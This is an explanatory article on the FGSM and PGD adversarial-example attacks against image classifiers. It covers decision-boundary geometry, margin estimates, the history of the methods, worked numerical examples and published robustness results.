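# FGSM and PGD adversarial examples and the geometry of decision boundaries

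## Classifiers, decision boundaries and small input changes

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning system that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the system gives a wrong answer. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, usually neural networks, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "truck". The standard algorithms for making adversarial examples include the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the image in a single step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes it in many small steps. Both compute the direction of change from the classifier's gradients, which measure how its output responds to a tiny change in each pixel.

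A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, each assigned a class. The surfaces where regions of different classes meet are its decision boundaries. An adversarial example lies on the other side of a decision boundary from the original image. Whether an FGSM or PGD attack succeeds therefore depends largely on how far away the boundary is, in which direction it lies and how sharply it curves.

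### Images as points

Much of the research into these attacks uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. It contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers (Stanford CS231n, *Lecture 2*, 2025). If each number is a coordinate, the image is a point x in a space with 3,072 axes. A change to the image is an arrow δ in that space, and the changed image is the point x + δ.

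The size of a change depends on the norm, the rule for measuring length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, gives 1 in both norms. This second change is smaller than the first in ℓ2 but much larger in ℓ∞, so a distance is hard to interpret unless the norm is stated. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) motivates the ℓ∞ norm by the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that.

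For an input x, the network calculates a score f_i(x), called a logit, for each class i and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_k exp(f_k) turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If i is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is L = −log p_i, which is close to zero when p_i is close to one and grows without limit as p_i approaches zero.

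Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇L, to find how the loss depends on the image. This gradient is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each pixel value. Goodfellow and colleagues note that backpropagation, which training already uses, computes it efficiently.

### Boundary distance and logit margin

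For the correct class i and another class j, let F(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x). F is positive where class i scores higher than class j, and the boundary between the two classes is the set of inputs where F = 0. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition, as do most works that measure the boundary. With more than two classes, "cat" and "dog" may tie at a point where "truck" scores higher than both, and the classifier's answer does not change there. The decision boundary proper therefore consists only of points where the tied scores are the two highest.

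The boundary distance of an image is the size of the smallest change that takes it to the decision boundary. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) equates this distance with the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. It is also commonly called the input-space margin. The logit margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) warns that the two margins are very different despite their similar names. The logit margin is easy to compute from the network's output. The boundary distance is hard to calculate, but it is what limits an attacker, because no smaller change can alter the predicted class.

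Multiplying every logit by 100 makes the logit margin 100 times larger but leaves each image's distance from the decision boundary unchanged, because two logits tie exactly where they tied before. In a two-class problem, a margin of 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 51% for the correct class, becomes a margin of 5 and a probability above 99%, yet the smallest input change that would cause a misclassification stays the same size.

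In ordinary training, too, the logit margin can grow while the boundary barely moves. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed a two-neuron network with a single number as input and two training points, at −1 and +1. The best boundary is at 0, equally far from both points. They prove that under gradient descent the weights keep growing in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, while the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only in proportion to one over that logarithm. At that rate, a boundary at 0.1 after a thousand steps would be at about 0.05 after a million. The output at the training points would have roughly doubled, while the distance from the boundary to the nearer point would have grown only from 0.90 to 0.95. The proof covers a minimal network and doesn't establish how large this gap is for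 an image classifier, but it shows that growth in the logit margin can't be treated as evidence that the boundary has moved farther from the training points.

### A first-order estimate of the distance

Elsayed and colleagues call the exact boundary distance of a deep network intractable. A cheap estimate comes from treating F as if it were linear around the image:

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + ∇F(x) · δ

For a correctly classified image F(x) is positive, and the change has to bring the right-hand side down to zero, so ∇F(x) · δ must equal −F(x). What remains is to find the smallest δ that does this. Hölder's inequality states that the product |∇F · δ| can never exceed ‖∇F‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1; the q-norm is known as the dual of the p-norm. It follows that ‖δ‖_p is at least |F(x)| / ‖∇F(x)‖_q. Since some δ always attains this minimum, the estimate is

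boundary distance ≈ |F(x)| / ‖∇F(x)‖_q

The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values. This is because, if every pixel value can change by up to ε, the fastest way to lower F is to change each one by the full ε in whichever direction lowers F. F then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, and reaches zero when ε = F / ‖∇F‖₁. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. Under this norm, the best change is directly opposite the gradient, and the distance to F = 0 is F / ‖∇F‖₂.

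For a two-pixel image with F = 1 and gradient (3, −4), the estimated ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is 1/(3 + 4), or about 0.14. The corresponding change lowers the first pixel and raises the second, each by that amount. The estimated ℓ2 distance is 1/5 = 0.2, with a change of −0.12 to the first pixel and +0.16 to the second. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies both F and its gradient by 100, so neither the estimates nor the true distances change.

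With several classes there is one such estimate for each rival class, and the smallest is the estimated distance to the nearest boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use this rule to pick the nearest boundary, which need not belong to the runner-up. If "cat" trails "dog" by 1 with a gradient norm of 2, its boundary is 0.5 away; if "deer" trails by 2 with a gradient norm of 8, its boundary is only 0.25 away. The estimate's main weakness is that it assumes F is linear. If F falls more steeply on the way to the boundary than at x, the true distance is shorter than the estimate; if F levels off, the distance is longer, or there is no boundary in that direction. The DeepFool algorithm therefore moves to the estimated boundary point, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the predicted class changes. *DeepFool* does not claim that the result is the smallest change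 possible. But the result is an actual misclassified image, so its distance from the original is an upper bound on the boundary distance, which the one-step formula does not guarantee.

*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) uses a signed version of the formula, which is positive for inputs on the correct side of the boundary and negative for inputs on the wrong side.

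FGSM and PGD usually follow the gradient of the loss and not that of F. Differentiating the cross-entropy shows how the two are related:

∇L = −Σ_{j≠i} p_j ∇F_ij

where F_ij is the difference F for the class pair i and j. With two classes the loss gradient points exactly opposite to ∇F, so the direction that raises the loss fastest is also the direction that lowers F fastest. With ten classes it is a blend of nine such directions, weighted by the probability of each wrong class, and it may not point at the nearest boundary. The weights also make it fragile. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, every p_j is close to zero and the loss gradient nearly vanishes, even if the boundary is close and ∇F is of ordinary size.

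### What a successful attack requires

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make to an image, measured in a stated norm. An attack on a correctly classified image succeeds only if a decision boundary lies within ε of the image and the search finds a point across that boundary that is also within ε.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier in d dimensions, a change in a random direction typically has to be on the order of √d times longer than the shortest change that alters the classification. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. A decision boundary may therefore lie well within the attacker's perturbation budget even though random noise of that size almost never reaches it, which is why attackers use gradients to choose a direction.

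Because of these two requirements, a successful attack proves that the boundary was within ε of the input, but a failed attack may mean either that the boundary is more than ε away or that the search missed it.

Most research on FGSM and PGD assumes white-box access, in which the attacker knows the network's structure and weights and can compute any gradient. Researchers report either the success rate or robust accuracy. The success rate is the share of attacked images, normally those the network originally classified correctly, on which the attack produces a wrong answer. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. If a network is right on 9,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and an attack succeeds on 5,700 of those, the success rate is 60% and robust accuracy is 38%. A better search might have found adversarial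 examples for some of the remaining 3,800 images, so 38% is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

### The discovery

Attacks of this kind grew out of computer security, where spammers and malware authors had long altered their material to get past filters. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, first published in 2013, developed this practice into a general method for any classifier with a usable gradient. Their algorithm, which is already projected gradient descent in outline, repeatedly takes a small step down the gradient of the classifier's score for "malicious" and moves the point back if it is beyond a maximum distance from the original.

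Biggio and colleagues tested their gradient-based attack on a detector of malicious PDF files, which counted how often certain keywords occurred in each file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal might break the file. Against a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary is flat, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade detection. Neural networks appeared much more robust, but Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the networks' output, where the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. Evasion became considerably more successful when they added a term that pulled the search towards known harmless files, which showed that the boundary was within reach for many files even though the plain gradient search had failed to find it.

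*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, December 2013) drew attention to image classifiers and gave adversarial examples their name. The researchers used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to search for small changes that would make a network misclassify an image. Goodfellow and colleagues, summarising this work, report that the method found such changes reliably, and that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, people could not tell the altered images from the originals. The same altered image often fooled other networks, even ones with a different structure or different training images.

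This was puzzling, because the networks did very well on ordinary test images. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy isolated pockets of the input space, so improbable that ordinary data almost never lands in one. The same networks' resistance to random noise seems to fit this explanation, but it fits equally well with a broad, flat boundary passing close to the image, which random noise would also be very unlikely to reach, by the √d result of Fawzi and colleagues. Nor is it obvious why separately trained networks should share the same pockets. Deciding between the two explanations requires measuring the boundary in many directions around ordinary images, and measurements by Paiton and colleagues contradict the idea of isolated pockets.

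## The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method makes an adversarial example from a single gradient computation. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it as a cheap replacement for the L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues, which was too expensive to repeat throughout training. The attacker calculates the slope of the loss for each pixel value, ignores how steep it is, and moves the value by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

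x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

The sign function returns +1 for a positive slope, −1 for a negative slope and 0 for a slope of zero. With a budget of 8/255, three pixel values with slopes of 0.003, −2 and 0.4 change by +8/255, −8/255 and +8/255. Many papers write J for the loss instead of L.

### Why only the signs matter

Moving a pixel with a slope of 0.003 as far as one with a slope of −2 may look wasteful, but it follows from the ℓ∞ budget. Write g for the gradient ∇L(x) and treat the loss as linear around the image:

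L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δ_k may take any value between −ε and +ε, independently of the other pixels. The attacker can therefore maximise each term separately. The term g_kδ_k is largest when δ_k = ε · sign(g_k), where it equals ε|g_k|. Together the terms raise the linearised loss by ε‖g‖₁, the largest increase possible within the budget. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) points out that FGSM is therefore guaranteed to find the best possible perturbation if the gradient is constant throughout the box of allowed changes. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) calls the method "fast" because it requires only one call to backpropagation.

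An ℓ2 budget leads to a different step, because a larger change to one pixel leaves less for the rest. The optimal change is therefore largest where the slopes are steepest. It equals ε · g/‖g‖₂, the gradient rescaled to length ε. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) uses this version, the fast gradient method, against neural networks that decode noisy transmissions.

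Both versions discard the size of the gradient, so the step is just as long when a network is very confident and its loss gradient is nearly zero. A small gradient makes FGSM fail only when the computer rounds its entries to exactly zero.

### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier with two classes, F(x) = w · x + b, where w is a list of weights, one for each pixel value. The loss falls as F rises, so its gradient points opposite to w, and FGSM changes the image by −ε · sign(w). The new score difference is

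F(x_adv) = F(x) − ε‖w‖₁

The image crosses the decision boundary exactly when F(x) < ε‖w‖₁, or equivalently F(x)/‖w‖₁ < ε, where the left-hand side is the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary. This formula was only an estimate for a neural network, but it is exact here because F is linear. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove the corresponding formula for every ℓp norm. FGSM therefore succeeds on a two-class linear classifier exactly when the boundary is closer than ε, so its success rate at a given ε is the share of images whose boundary distance is below ε.

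Suppose an image has three pixel values, the weights are w = (2, −1, 0.5), and F(x) = 0.7. The absolute weights add up to 3.5, so the ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is 0.7/3.5 = 0.2. With ε = 0.1, FGSM lowers F by 0.35, to 0.35, and the answer stays the same. With ε = 0.25, it lowers F by 0.875, to −0.175, and the answer changes. The ℓ2 distance is 0.7/√5.25, or about 0.306, and the shortest change in that norm is roughly (−0.27, +0.13, −0.07), most of it in the pixel with the largest weight. The change to that pixel exceeds an ℓ∞ limit of 0.25, although FGSM succeeds within that limit.

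In the second case, FGSM overshot the boundary, since a step of just over 0.2 would have crossed it. FGSM always takes a step of the full allowed size, so the size of its perturbation doesn't indicate how far away the boundary is. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest possible change.

With three or more classes, FGSM can miss a nearby boundary even if every logit is linear, because the loss gradient combines the directions towards all the rival classes. Suppose the correct class leads "cat" by 1 and "truck" by 5. Darkening one pixel reduces the lead over cat by 10 per unit, and brightening it reduces the lead over truck by 100 per unit. The boundary with truck is closer, at a distance of 0.05, while the boundary with cat is at 0.1. But cat is so much more probable than truck that it dominates the gradient,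 so FGSM darkens the pixel. With a budget of 0.06, this only reduces the lead over cat to 0.4, and the attack fails. Brightening the pixel by 0.06 would have put truck ahead of the correct class by 1.

### The effect of dimension

A linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights. If each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, their absolute values add up to 30.72. FGSM with ε = 8/255 then lowers F by about 0.96, although each pixel value contributes only about 0.0003.

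If a coin toss decides the direction for each pixel instead, most of the contributions cancel. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is ε‖w‖₂, or about 0.017. The aligned step has √3072 ≈ 55 times the effect of typical noise of the same ℓ∞ size. For an image with F = 0.5, FGSM reaches the boundary with ε of about 4/255. Random noise of 8/255 would need a shift of almost 29 standard deviations to reach it.

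The ratio between the two effects depends on the weights as well as the number of pixels. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove that under the ℓ∞ norm it is of the order of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This quantity equals 1 if a classifier uses only one pixel, however large the image is, and noise then does about as well as FGSM. It is about 1.5 in the three-pixel example, and it grows in proportion to √d for weights pointing in a random direction. FGSM is so much stronger than noise because the classifier spreads its weights over many pixels.

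### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples with this arithmetic. If a linear classifier has n weights of average absolute size m, a perturbation of ε per input, matched to the signs of the weights, changes the output by εmn. This change grows with n, while the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm stays at ε. In an image with thousands of pixels, changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. Earlier explanations relied on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Theirs requires no nonlinearity, so it also covers linear models, which are vulnerable too.

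The argument extends to deep networks only if they behave almost linearly over the distance ε. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this because engineers choose nearly linear components to make networks easier to train. A ReLU, for instance, passes a positive input through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Even sigmoid units are carefully tuned to operate mostly in the nearly straight middle part of their S-shaped curve.

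They also traced the ten logits of a maxout network as they moved one handwritten "4" along its FGSM direction. The logits were visibly piecewise linear in ε, and the network misclassified the image over a wide range of ε. Along that line, the adversarial examples formed one continuous region rather than the isolated pockets Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, but the plot covers only one image and one direction.

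The near-linearity of deep networks is still the standard explanation for the success of FGSM, given for example in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). Critics of this explanation include Tanay and Griffin, who point out that the scores of ordinary images can grow with the number of pixels just as fast as the effect of the perturbation.

### The 2014 results

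Most of the original experiments used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed a change of 0.25 to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 64 of the 255 grey levels and plainly visible, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered digits. These are the error rates they reported on FGSM examples:

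| Classifier | Data | ε | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% |
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% |
| Average of twelve maxout networks | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% |

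Logistic regression is a two-class linear classifier, so its error rate also measures how close the digits are to the boundary. The model misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of the altered ones, so nearly every digit lay within 0.25 of the boundary. For the neural networks, the error rates give only a minimum for the share of inputs that close to the boundary. Many of the 10.6% of digits that the maxout network still classified correctly may also have been within 0.25 of it.

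The CIFAR-10 budget is not comparable with the 8/255 common in later work, because preprocessing had rescaled the pixel values to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. In a separate ImageNet demonstration, a perturbation the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time.

The networks were usually confident in their mistakes. The maxout network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%, and the CIFAR-10 network 96.6%. The radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored example, had an average confidence of only 1.2% when it was wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues considered such networks naturally immune in the sense that their confidence drops when they are fooled, and took this as support for the linear explanation. The networks differ less in boundary distance. The radial basis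 function network still misclassified more than half of the altered digits, so the boundary was within 0.25 for about half of them. It may have been that close for some of the others too, because a single gradient poorly approximates such a nonlinear function and the attack could have missed nearby adversarial examples.

### Clipping to valid pixel values

Adding ε to a pixel that is already white pushes its value above the valid range, so most implementations clip the result to that range, usually 0 to 1 or 0 to 255. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes clipping as optional in CleverHans, a software library of standard attacks. Two FGSM results with the same ε are not comparable if only one attack clipped its images.

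The derivation still holds with clipping, because the allowed changes still form a box, with some sides shorter, and the clipped step still goes to its best corner. But clipping can stop the step from reaching the boundary. Suppose the first pixel in the three-pixel example has a value of 0.1 and FGSM would lower it by 0.25. Clipping stops it at 0, so F falls by 0.2 instead of 0.5. If the other two pixels have room to move, F ends at 0.125 and the attack fails. The ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is still 0.2, but the nearest valid image on the other side is 0.33 away.

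### Targeted steps

The basic method pushes the image away from its correct class without choosing a new one. To aim for a particular class t, the attacker calculates the loss as if t were the correct label and steps in the direction that lowers it:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇L_t(x))

With only two classes, the targeted step is the same as the untargeted one. The choice of target matters on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, because an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. Kurakin and colleagues proposed targeting the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which usually has little in common with the true one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio also tried a randomly chosen class in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016).

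### Random starts

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, added a random step before the gradient step. Their attack moves every pixel up or down by α at random, computes the gradient at the new point, and then moves each pixel by the remaining ε − α in the direction of the gradient's sign. No pixel changes by more than ε in total, and the attack still needs only one gradient.

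The random step weakens the attack on a linear classifier. With α = ε/2, half of the budget goes to noise that mostly cancels, and the average shift in the 3,072-weight example falls from 0.96 to 0.48. But the random step strengthened the attack on three ordinarily trained ImageNet networks. Tramèr and colleagues tested the least-likely-class version on 10,000 images with a budget of 16/256, and adding the random step raised the error rate from 60.2% to 70.5% on Inception v4, from 69.6% to 80.0% on Inception v3 and from 50.7% to 56.3% on Inception ResNet v2. They concluded that the loss tends to be less smooth right next to the images than a short distance away, so the gradient at the image itself can be misleading. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the linear explanation, under which the gradient would be the same at both points.

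Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) developed a second form in *Fast Is Better than Free* for training on FGSM examples. It draws the starting point uniformly from the whole box, takes a step of chosen size and clips the total change back to ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that this shortens the perturbation on average. With ε = 8/255 and Wong and colleagues' step of 10/255, its ℓ2 length is about that of a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the shorter length is the real benefit, because a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance.

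### What the method assumes

FGSM measures the gradient at x and then moves each pixel by ε, so it relies on the gradient's signs at x remaining correct over that distance. If the slope for each pixel keeps its sign throughout the box, moving any pixel to the end of its range that FGSM chooses never lowers the loss. The corner FGSM picks therefore maximizes the loss over the box, even if the slopes become steeper or shallower along the way.

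A few wrong signs weaken the attack only a little. In the 3,072-weight example, getting 10% of them wrong would reduce the shift in F from 0.96 to 0.77. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) uses this tolerance to skip backpropagation. It predicts the gradient from one layer's activations with a simple linear formula, then steps along the predicted signs.

A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proves that if the boundary computed from the linear function at x is closer than the edge of x's region, the distance formula gives the true boundary distance. With two classes, FGSM is then certain to succeed for any ε between the distance to the boundary and the distance to the region's edge. The guarantee doesn't extend beyond that edge because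 the slopes change there.

Once the gradient's signs change, a larger budget can make FGSM weaker. Suppose that, as one pixel brightens, F falls from 0.5 to −0.5 over a distance of 0.1 and then rises again at the same rate. The boundary is 0.05 away. FGSM succeeds with ε = 0.1, but with ε = 0.25 it steps past the misclassified stretch to a point where F = 1.

Something similar seems to happen in real networks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained Inception v3 with a single step towards the least likely class. Its accuracy fell from 78.4% on unaltered ImageNet images to 30.8% at ε = 2/255 and 27.2% at both 4/255 and 8/255, then rose to 29.5% at 16/255. A larger ε can never raise the accuracy of a two-class linear classifier. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, accuracy under the untargeted version also stayed roughly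 level up to ε = 32/255, and approached zero only near 128/255, when the perturbation had made the images unrecognisable even to people.

More direct measurements of the assumption give mixed results. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine between the gradient at x and the gradient at a random point in the box, which is 1 for a linear function and close to 0 when the two gradients have nothing in common. For a ResNet-18, a common image network, it was 0.85 before any training. Tramèr and colleagues compared single-step and multi-step perturbations for a trained Inception v3. The two would coincide for a two-class linear classifier, but their average cosine was only 0.13. Random directions in this space of over 260,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.002. The single step is therefore informative, but it still differs greatly from the multi-step perturbation.

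At ε = 16/255, one step towards the least likely class left Inception v3 with 29.5% accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues reduced this to 0.7% by taking many small steps towards the same class and recomputing the gradient each time. For at least 28.8% of the images, therefore, the boundary was within the budget but the single step missed it.

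## Projected gradient descent

FGSM misses many boundaries that lie within its budget because it uses the gradient at only one point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. It treats the attack as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the allowed change δ with the highest loss:

maximise L(x + δ) over all δ in S

S is the set of allowed changes. For an ℓ∞ budget it is the box in which no pixel value changes by more than ε, and for an ℓ2 budget it is a ball of radius ε. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each step computes

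x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. The method has "descent" in its name although it climbs the loss, because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

A complete ℓ∞ attack on one image runs as follows:

1. Start at the image itself or at a random point in the box around it.
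2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return each pixel value that has left its allowed range to the nearest end of that range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If the network still classifies the result correctly, start again from another random point, up to a chosen number of restarts.

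With a single step of size ε from the image itself, this procedure is FGSM.

### Steps and projections

PGD uses the same step directions as the one-step attacks, which are the sign of the gradient under an ℓ∞ budget and the gradient rescaled to length α under an ℓ2 budget. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses one formula for both attacks, changing only the step direction and the allowed set.

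For ℓ∞, the projection clips each pixel value separately. With ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, a pixel that starts at 250 must stay between 242 and 255, the highest valid value, so a step to 257 ends at 255. For ℓ2, if the change δ is longer than ε, the projection multiplies every entry by ε/‖δ‖₂. A two-pixel change of (3, 4) has length 5, so with ε = 2 it becomes (1.2, 1.6). The attack can then clip the pixel values to the valid range without leaving the ball, because clipping only moves them back towards the original image.

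In *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, Haldar and Song (2023) analyse the limit of infinitely small steps, using the plain gradient instead of its sign. The image then follows a continuous path along which the loss never falls. A pixel value that reaches the edge of the box stops there while the others continue. The path ends where no movement within the box raises the loss to first order. This point may be a local maximum or a saddle point, where the loss surface is level to first order but still rises in some directions. Steps of finite size, by contrast, can lower the loss.

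*Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether using the size of the gradient improves the attack, by comparing signed steps with steps along the plain gradient. Both attacks used ε = 8/255 against a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist PGD. Signed steps reduced the network's accuracy to 65.5% after one step and 43.2% after seven. Plain-gradient steps reduced it to 58.7% and 44.5%, so they were stronger at first but slightly weaker after seven steps. By then, 86.9% of pixel values had reached their limit in the signed attack, compared with 59.1% in the plain-gradient attack.

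Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker result partly to clipping, which discards the part of each step that goes past the limit. Their version of the attack keeps an unclipped copy of the perturbation, adds each plain gradient step to that copy, and clips only what it feeds to the network. It reached 42.9%. Across 19 combinations of network and budget, robust accuracy was at most 1.15 percentage points lower under this version than under signed PGD, so using the sign weakens the attack only slightly.

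### From the basic iterative method to PGD

Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors had already combined gradient steps with a projection back to within the allowed distance. For image networks, Kurakin and colleagues described the signed version in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* and called it the basic iterative method. It starts at the original image and changes each pixel value by 1 on the 0–255 scale at every step. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. They chose this rule to let the perturbation reach the edge of the box while keeping the computation manageable. On Inception v3, the method was more effective than FGSM for ε below 48, but increasing ε beyond that did not improve it further.

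Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added the random start and made the attack one half of a larger problem:

minimise over θ the average of max_{δ in S} L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct class. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training on the attacked images. In this formulation, FGSM and the basic iterative method both attempt to solve the inner problem, and PGD is a more thorough attempt.

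For CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2/255 in training and 20 in their hardest test. For MNIST, with ε = 0.3, they used 40 steps of 0.01 in training and up to 100 in tests. The size and number of steps have to suit ε, because after a random start a pixel value may need to move 2ε, from one end of its allowed range to the other. On MNIST that takes 60 steps of 0.01, so a run of 40 may be too short for some pixels.

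PGD can be weaker than FGSM if its steps are much too small. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that, against classifiers of tabular cybersecurity data, PGD did worse than FGSM when its steps were 0.01 and overtook it only when they were 0.05 or larger. The paper attributes this to the way such data are normalised, but small steps can limit PGD on images too, because ten steps of 0.01 cannot change any value by more than 0.1, however large ε is.

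### A curved boundary

A constructed example shows what the extra gradients contribute. Let u and v be the changes to two pixel values, and let the score difference between the correct class and its only rival be

F(u, v) = 0.6 − u − 0.1v + 0.8v²

The classifier is correct where F is positive. The attack starts at (0, 0), where F = 0.6, and has a budget of ε = 1. The slope of F in u is −1 everywhere. The slope in v is −0.1 + 1.6v, so as v increases from 0, F falls until v reaches 0.0625 and then rises.

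At the starting point both slopes are negative, so FGSM raises both values by 1. It lands on (1, 1), where F = 0.3, and fails. It would fail with any other budget too, because F at the point (ε, ε) is 0.6 − 1.1ε + 0.8ε², which never drops below about 0.22. PGD with α = 0.25 and no random start takes a different path:

| Step | u | v | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
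| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.375 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |

After the first step, the slope for v has changed sign, so PGD moves v back down while u continues to rise. The third step crosses the decision boundary. The attack succeeds because PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, and the steps need not be small. A second step of the full size 1 from FGSM's endpoint would reach (1, 0), where F = −0.4.

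The nearest boundary point is at about (0.597, 0.0625), so the true ℓ∞ distance is about 0.597. The first-order estimate from the starting point, 0.6/1.1 or about 0.545, is too short because it assumes that raising v will keep helping.

### Past the boundary

PGD maximises the loss rather than looking for the nearest boundary point. In the example, the first misclassified point is 0.75 from the start, but PGD continues to the edge of the box, at a distance of 1. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, 86.9% of pixel values were at their limit, which shows the same tendency in a real network. As with FGSM, the size of the final perturbation is therefore only an upper bound on the boundary distance, and often a loose one.

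The step at which the prediction first changes gives a tighter bound on the distance to the boundary. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, recorded this step for twelve networks trained to resist attacks, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar, with 100 classes) and ImageNet. They started at the original image and used steps of ε/4. Among the images whose prediction PGD changed, the median was three steps for eleven networks and two for the other. Three steps of ε/4 cannot move any pixel value by more than 0.75ε, so for at least half of these images the boundary was within three quarters of the budget. Doldo and colleagues point out that the standard PGD code in three popular software libraries always runs to the last step, without checking whether the attack has already succeeded.

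In the last rows of the table, the fixed step size makes PGD alternate endlessly between (1, 0) and (1, 0.25), so it never reaches the lowest value of F in the box, which is about −0.403 at (1, 0.0625). The attack still succeeds here because both points are misclassified. But if the constant in F were 1.002 instead of 0.6, F would be 0.002 at one of the two points, 0.027 at the other, and about −0.001 at (1, 0.0625). PGD would then never find an adversarial example, although the boundary would be just within the budget and steps of 0.0625 would find one.

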